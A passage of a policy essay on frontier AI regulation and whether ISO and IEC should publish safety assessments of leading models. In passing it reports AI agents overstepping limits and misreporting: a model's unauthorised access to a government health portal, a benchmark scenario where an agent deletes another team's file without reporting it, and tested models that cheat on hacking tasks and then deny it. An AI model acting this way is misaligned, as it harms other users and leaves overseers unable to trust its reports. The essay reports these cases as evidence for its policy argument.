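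According to PolicyRisk, the bill would have a Commerce Department official license auditors under conflict-of-interest rules and would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Ignoring such an order could cost up to $10 million and lead to criminal charges. *Congress moves at tech pace* explains that GAO would report every year on whether auditors were still independent of the companies they audit.

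An earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act would have had CAISI certify auditors, Cybersecurity Dive reported. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* argues that the July version would leave enforcement to an unprepared and underpowered office. It also objects that officials could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, so they couldn't extend the law to a dangerous model trained with less computing power than the threshold.

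Congress also has to decide what happens to the state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered a June draft that would have overridden them for three years. The revised November bill set a federal floor instead, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). A floor normally leaves states free to be stricter. The present Congress ends in early January 2027, and sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then.

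In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) sets out OpenAI's position that states should require disclosure and independent audits but leave highly technical reviews to federal experts. This division makes sense for tests that need classified information, but it would work badly if the federal testers lacked money or could not publish their results.

California may go further anyway. In November, a report commissioned by its governor recommended giving the state the power to order emergency shutdowns and place independent monitors inside AI companies. The governor-elect has said he will start working with the legislature on the recommendations in January.

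Australia announced its plan to impose safety duties on frontier AI companies on 10 November, after a review of an OpenAI model's unauthorised access to a government health portal. EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) lists duties to permit independent evaluations and to comply with standards as they change. The second duty could solve the problem of laws citing outdated editions of a standard, but it would also let whoever updates the standard change a company's legal duties. A new regulator could impose penalties, though the government hasn't said how large.

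### Comparing the routes

RAND's four models cover most of these routes. Mitch and colleagues based them on interviews with experts and on seven American compliance systems in fields such as nuclear power and health care.

| RAND's model | Closest example | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | FRONTIER Act, EU AI Act | High | High | High |
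| Authorisation for federal use | Government purchasing | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry-led certification | Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Voluntary testing agreements with CAISSI | Low | Low | Low |

The ratings are the researchers' judgements, not measurements, and they concern protecting models from theft and misuse. Access matters more for assessing what models can do. Of these routes, only law can compel access to the models of every developer within the government's jurisdiction.

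Industry-led certification has an advantage over government enforcement because developers may take rules more seriously if they helped write them, and their engineers know which tests are practical. In RAND's version, companies would choose whether to join, but members would have to follow the rules. The scheme would include outside audits, a public register of certified companies and the power to withdraw a certificate. The Standards Authority has reportedly planned only parts of this scheme so far.

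The routes can also work together. A law could require an annual assessment and leave the test method to a standards body, and a purchaser could demand a better result than the law requires. Illinois has already passed an audit requirement, but auditors there still have no international standard for testing a frontier model's abilities.

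## The case for international standards bodies, premise by premise

ISO and IEC could write the missing test methods without publishing anything about a particular model. The argument that they should also publish regular assessments has four premises:

1. The public and governments need comparable, repeated assessments of leading models.
2. Existing assessments don't meet that need.
3. International standards bodies are better placed to meet it than the alternatives.
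4. They could do so without damaging their main work.

The first two premises show only that somebody should publish assessments. The argument needs the other two to show that ISO or IEC should do so.

The argument is strongest for countries that can't test a frontier model themselves. Moldova's president signed September's call for control of frontier AI, but the country has no institute in the network that tests models. Its officials must rely on developers' reports, the few results that foreign governments publish, and private ratings that measure different things. ISO has members in 170 countries, including the United States and China, and companies around the world already use its documents. If ISO published results every quarter, Moldova would have a source that no single government or developer controls.

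### Do governments and the public need comparable assessments?

Governments already make decisions about particular models without a common way to assess them. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic briefly withdrew both, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). OpenAI then agreed to offer GPT-5.6 first to partners the government had approved. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, a newsletter article published at the time, argues that this amounted to licensing and that even the administration didn't know what safety standards a company had to meet.

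Other governments have asked for help with the same problem. The September statement, as published by the President of the Republic of Finland, calls for qualified evaluators to have enough access to assess risks and for countries in every region to have "trusted evaluation". The first version had signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the Dutch government's version a day later had 21 countries.

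One objection is that a government preparing for an attack doesn't need to compare models. If any available model can help someone break into a hospital's network, the hospital has to defend itself, whichever company made the model. UK AISI's report on trends gives governments this kind of warning without naming models.

Governments and customers have to decide which models to buy, approve or restrict. The Commerce Department's order applied to two named models. Without comparable assessment results, nobody outside the government could check whether officials were treating similar models alike. The officials may have had secret evidence, but other governments couldn't use it.

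The first premise therefore holds, but it doesn't require a single ranking. Ranking models by hacking ability might even encourage developers to compete for first place. Separate results for each ability and safeguard would be more useful, and testers would have to repeat the tests because abilities and safeguards change between releases.

### Do existing assessments already meet the need?

CAISI's recent public reports deal with Chinese models, and UK AISI publishes evaluations only occasionally. Five private ratings fill some of the gap.

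| Rating | What it measures | Main sources of money |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's Capabilities Index | General ability, estimated from many benchmarks | Charitable donors, with some paid work for developers |
| Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index | General ability; the company also compares price and speed | Subscriptions and private benchmarking for companies |
| MLCommons' AILuminate | How often a model gives harmful answers to written prompts | Members, including AI developers |
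| Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index | Developers' safety practices | Donors |
| Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker | Safeguards against misuse, and how agents behave | A start-up that sells AI security services |

Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis both try to measure general ability, but they can rank models differently. Artificial Analysis takes a weighted average of scores on its chosen benchmarks. Epoch AI uses item response theory, as CAISI does.

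AILuminate covers 12 kinds of hazard, including violent crime, weapons and self-harm. In the first version, from December 2024, a model got the middle grade, "Good", if it gave between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many harmful answers as a set of reference models. If the reference rate was 2%, models with rates of 1% and 3% could both be graded "Good".

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asks a panel of experts to grade companies on areas such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and plans for keeping control of more capable systems. In December 2024 the panel gave Meta an F, while AILuminate rated Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model "Good" in the same month. Both ratings could be right, because a company can release a model that refuses most harmful requests and still have poor plans for its next one.

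Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched on 1 December 2026, comes closest to the testing version of the proposal. The company's researchers write the benchmarks, run new models on them and publish every result, but keep the test items private. At launch it had 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models.

One of the benchmarks measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, a tester asked an agent to free up space in storage that several teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

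OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, 62.8%. These figures are averages across 25 scenarios, so a model with a low rate could still cheat often in one of them. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%, the same as a model that cheated 4% of the time in every scenario. A customer whose work resembled that one scenario would need to know which of the two models they had.

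*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models UK AISI tested in July cheated on hacking tasks, and that most didn't admit it when asked. These results sound much worse, but all five models could have cheated even if each did so rarely. A model that cheats in only 0.8% of runs has about a 91% chance of cheating at least once in 300 independent runs. The two testers also used different tasks and models, so their results don't show whether cheating became less common between July and December.

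Different ratings can also favour different developers. Claude Fable 5.2 had a rate of 4.1% on Gray Swan's cheating test, worse than GPT-6.2 Astra's, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA. Epoch AI rated the two roughly level on its index but put Fable 5.2 well ahead in its smaller study of real work.

Some of the funding creates conflicts of interest. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of maths problems that Epoch AI produced, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI disclosed the funding only in December 2024, around the time OpenAI announced a high score on the benchmark. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Outsiders can't check Gray Swan's private tasks to rule out favouritism towards OpenAI's models, though his board seat doesn't show that there was any.

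Someone who rejects the second premise could point out that these ratings are free to read, name the models and appear quickly. Gray Swan's tracker launched with results for Gemini 4 Neon, which was less than two weeks old. ISO would have trouble publishing results that quickly. Readers can also learn more from several ratings than from one official report.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the world simply needs more scores, but the ratings have no common format and mostly cover models that customers can already use. A start-up or charity can also stop publishing them when its money or interest runs out. These gaps are why the second premise holds. A common standard would help make the ratings comparable, but ISO has no more power than Gray Swan to make a developer hand over an unreleased model.

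### Are standards bodies better placed than the alternatives?

ISO and IEC have several possible competitors. Some already exist, but governments would have to create an AI agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

| Possible publisher | Expertise | Access to models | Legitimacy | Speed | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO and IEC | Few testers of their own | None guaranteed | High for agreed rules | Slow | Member with a vote |
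| Network of AI institutes | High | Some members test models before release, if developers agree | Limited by its small membership | Fairly fast | Not a member |
| UN or IAEA-type agency | Would have to recruit testers | Potentially strong, with a treaty and national laws | High if most countries joined | Years to set up | Would have to agree to join |
| International scientific panels | High, but they don't run tests | Mainly published evidence | High for reviews of research | About a year per full report | Chinese experts take part |

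*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* made a similar comparison in 2024, but for writing standards rather than publishing assessments. It rated three groups for responsiveness, legitimacy and expertise.

| Group | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Suitable work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institutes from the US, its allies and the EU | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds and test methods |
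| The US and China, perhaps with those allies | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| The ISO/IEC committee on AI | Low | High | Low | Shared vocabulary and technical interfaces |

By these ratings, the institutes should do the work closest to assessing frontier models, and they could later submit their methods to ISO and IEC. According to the paper, ISO and IEC respond to members' proposals rather than setting their own agenda. ISO's staff therefore couldn't decide by themselves to start rating models.

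The ratings are only judgements, and the paper predates the political changes at the American institute. A network that includes that institute now looks less independent than it did in 2024. But the paper was right that the institutes have most of the testing experience. The members of ISO's AI committee are general national standards bodies. They gather opinions from their countries' experts, so they can depend on industry for advice. The paper suggests that the institutes could reduce this dependence by becoming these bodies' main advisers on AI.

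#### China's place in each plan

China's participation is the best reason to prefer ISO. China votes in the ISO/IEC committee on AI and leads many of the projects on AI standards. It isn't in the network of institutes, and neither China nor the United States signed the September statement or the Paris declaration. Britain, France and Japan also didn't sign the September statement at first, but they signed in Paris.

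If the network ranked a Chinese model last, Chinese officials could easily dismiss the result as a judgement by China's rivals. American officials would probably dismiss a Chinese ranking of American models for the same reason. Both countries would find it harder to dismiss a result from a method they had helped to write in ISO.

OpenAI's plan of 21 September, *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, would leave this problem in place. It proposes that the United States lead work on common measurements and incident reporting, carried out through CAISI and national industry bodies. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*, the work would build on institutes in Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan, Kenya, Korea, Singapore and the United Kingdom, but not China.

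The standards would cover three areas:

- how much progress AI is making towards developing its own successors, and how much of a company's research it does without people
- human oversight, including which automated research should trigger an immediate review
- how to classify, track and report incidents, with common levels of severity.

OpenAI said each government would decide whether to put the standards into law, and that they would not be licences or compulsory reviews before release. It also said they should not favour particular companies or countries. That would be hard to guarantee if CAISI ran the process, because part of its job is to promote American dominance in standards. OpenAI has separately promised industry-led standards "with or without government support".

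The plan's first area is valuable because no public benchmark can show how much of a developer's research is done by AI. That would require records from inside the company. But shared measurements would be closer to the method-only version than to a regular public assessment. Sam Altman had asked for more in July, proposing a US-led forum that would provide "expert and impartial analysis of capabilities and risks". SiliconANGLE also reports that analysts at the Brookings Institution, a think tank, think governments should accept the companies' offer to help only if the result is enforceable.

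The United States and China have meanwhile discussed a narrower arrangement. *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track* (Curi, 2026) reports that in September the US treasury secretary and a Chinese vice-premier talked about notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety* (Ruberry, 2026) mentions a possible hotline. It's much easier for a country to agree to report accidents than to accept a rival's ranking of its companies, and the talks fit the 2024 paper's suggestion that the two countries start with incidents.

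#### An agency like the IAEA

Altman cited the IAEA as one model for his forum. The IAEA began work in 1957, more than three years after President Eisenhower proposed it. Its inspectors visit nuclear sites and check countries' records of nuclear material. An AI agency with similar powers could examine unreleased models, which ISO can't do.

Powerful countries would first have to agree to let an international agency in. Inspectors can see a uranium enrichment plant and measure what is inside, but a data centre training a frontier model may look the same as one running customers' websites. So the agency would need access to the developers' computers and records as well as the building.

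The IAEA isn't a good precedent for public rankings either. It publishes general conclusions about whether countries are keeping their agreements, but keeps most inspection details confidential. Countries might accept an AI inspectorate only on similar terms, and then its findings would do little to help a hospital choose a model.

The UN already has a standards agency, ITU, but the 2024 paper expresses doubt about giving it this work. ITU's critics say weak procedures have let through poor or politically motivated proposals, and some large American companies have left. A new UN agency could have stricter rules, but its members would have to agree on them.

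#### Scientific panels

The International AI Safety Report is a research review written by about 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The first edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Bengio's team published two shorter updates in late 2025 because the field was changing too quickly for an annual report. The UN has its own panel of 40 scientists, which is supposed to report every year. The General Assembly appointed the scientists in February 2026, although the United States voted against it.

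Both panels have Chinese and American members or advisers, and neither has to win a vote in a standards committee, so they are well placed to explain why two laboratories disagree or to judge whether evidence from many tests is consistent. But they don't run tests, and they normally can't get results that developers withhold.

#### What ISO would add

A supporter of the publishing version could reply that ISO wouldn't need its own testers, since accredited laboratories could do the testing. This would solve the expertise problem if enough laboratories qualified, but many of the qualified testers would come from the government institutes and private evaluators that can already publish their own results. ISO would add common rules and a more widely trusted name.

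The third premise is therefore true for writing and approving methods, where China's vote and ISO's open membership are advantages, but not for running tests, because the institutes have more skill and better access. For publishing results, it depends on whether ISO's members would interfere with an unwelcome report.

### A national champion in last place

Suppose the ISO/IEC committee on AI has to approve a report that scores the safety of the leading models of three countries, X, Y and Z, from 0 to 100, where higher is safer. X's model comes from the company that X's government most wants to succeed abroad.

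| Country of model | Cyber safeguards | Biology safeguards | Chemistry safeguards | Resistance to hijacking | Average of four tests | Average without hijacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 78 | 72 | 72 | 42 | 66 | 74 |
| Y | 70 | 75 | 65 | 82 | 73 | 70 |
| Z | 80 | 70 | 75 | 59 | 71 | 75 |

X's model comes last, with an average of 66. X's national body would need technical grounds to vote against the report, but it could easily find some. Hijacking scores depend on the tools a laboratory gives an agent, and experts haven't agreed on the best way to test agents. X's delegates could honestly ask the committee to leave out the hijacking test.

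Without the hijacking test, X's model rises to second place and Y's falls to last. Y's delegates could then object that hijacking is the most important test for customers who use agents, and they might also be right. Changing the tests can't solve the problem because every ranking puts somebody last.

The chair would have to look for a compromise, because a country that is home to a leading developer is hard to dismiss as an unimportant part of the interests concerned. The committee could remove the models' names, or replace the scores with grades so broad that all three models get the same one. It could also publish each test's scores separately with no average, which would be reasonable. X might still object to that version because its 42 for hijacking would stand out.

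If the committee went ahead anyway, X could try to stop the report in the formal vote, since the voting rules don't require a member to abstain when its own company is involved. X would need 11 allies if all 45 participating members voted and nobody else did. But most of those members don't have a company in the table, and they might abstain rather than offend a trading partner. If 30 of them abstained, X would need only three allies.

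X could also win by waiting. The enquiry vote takes 12 weeks, about as long as the gap between quarterly reports. If X's company released a new model during that time, X's delegates could truthfully say the report was out of date.

Committees could approve a report under these conditions, but it would probably be late and vague. A reader wouldn't know whether a test was missing because it was unreliable or because somebody had done badly on it.

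The dispute could spread to ISO's normal work. At the moment, a country can support a good test method even if its companies would score badly, because ISO doesn't publish the scores. If ISO published rankings, each vote on a method would also affect a future ranking. Some refrigerators, for example, cope better than others with a warm room, so the temperature of the test room affects their results. Companies already have some interest in such details because energy labels affect sales, but delegates would have more to gain from arguing about them if IEC named the worst refrigerator.

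### Could ISO keep its members away from the results?

ISO could avoid this vote by having its members approve the tests, the format and the publication dates before anyone knew the scores. A separate unit would then publish the results without asking the members again, and countries could correct factual errors but not block a report. X's delegates would find it harder to object to a test if they didn't yet know how their company would do on it.

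Some international organisations publish comparisons that embarrass their members. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, has compared school students' results since 2000 in a programme called PISA. Mexico has continued to take part despite repeatedly placing near the bottom among OECD members. But a poor rating of an AI model might make foreign customers switch to another country's product, which a poor PISA result doesn't do.

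The World Bank's annual *Doing Business* report ranked countries by how easy their rules made it to run a company. The law firm WilmerHale investigated and found that staff had changed China's data for the 2018 edition under pressure from the bank's leaders. The changes moved China from 85th place to 78th, at a time when the bank wanted its members, including China, to support an increase in its capital. Kristalina Georgieva, one of the leaders concerned, rejected the findings about her role. The bank stopped publishing the report in 2021.

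The bank's need for its members' money was enough to put its staff under pressure, without any member country voting on the ranking. ISO depends on its members for dues and experts, so a separate unit inside ISO could face similar pressure. Giving the unit its own funding, fixed publication dates and public records of every change would help, but members could still rewrite the rules after a bad result.

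The fourth premise is therefore false if members approve each report. It might be true if a legally separate organisation published the results under rules members had agreed in advance. But it would have to earn trust through its own record, as Euro NCAP did, because ISO's reputation comes from a procedure that the separate organisation wouldn't use.

### Which version survives

The method-only version is consistent with all four premises, although others would have to use the method to produce the assessments that the first premise calls for. The publishing version could work through a separate organisation, but little in the argument supports having ISO or IEC run it. The testing version fails on the third premise because the standards bodies would have to build what the institutes already have.

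The signatories of the Paris declaration, as published by Government.nl, have agreed on a shared public repository that could include red-teaming protocols and stress-test results. ISO and IEC could define a common format for it. UK AISI, Gray Swan and China's CAICT could then each publish under their own names, and readers could see where they disagreed without ISO's members voting on who was right. The format could require publishers to disclose the funding and access behind each result and to list the tests they had announced in advance.
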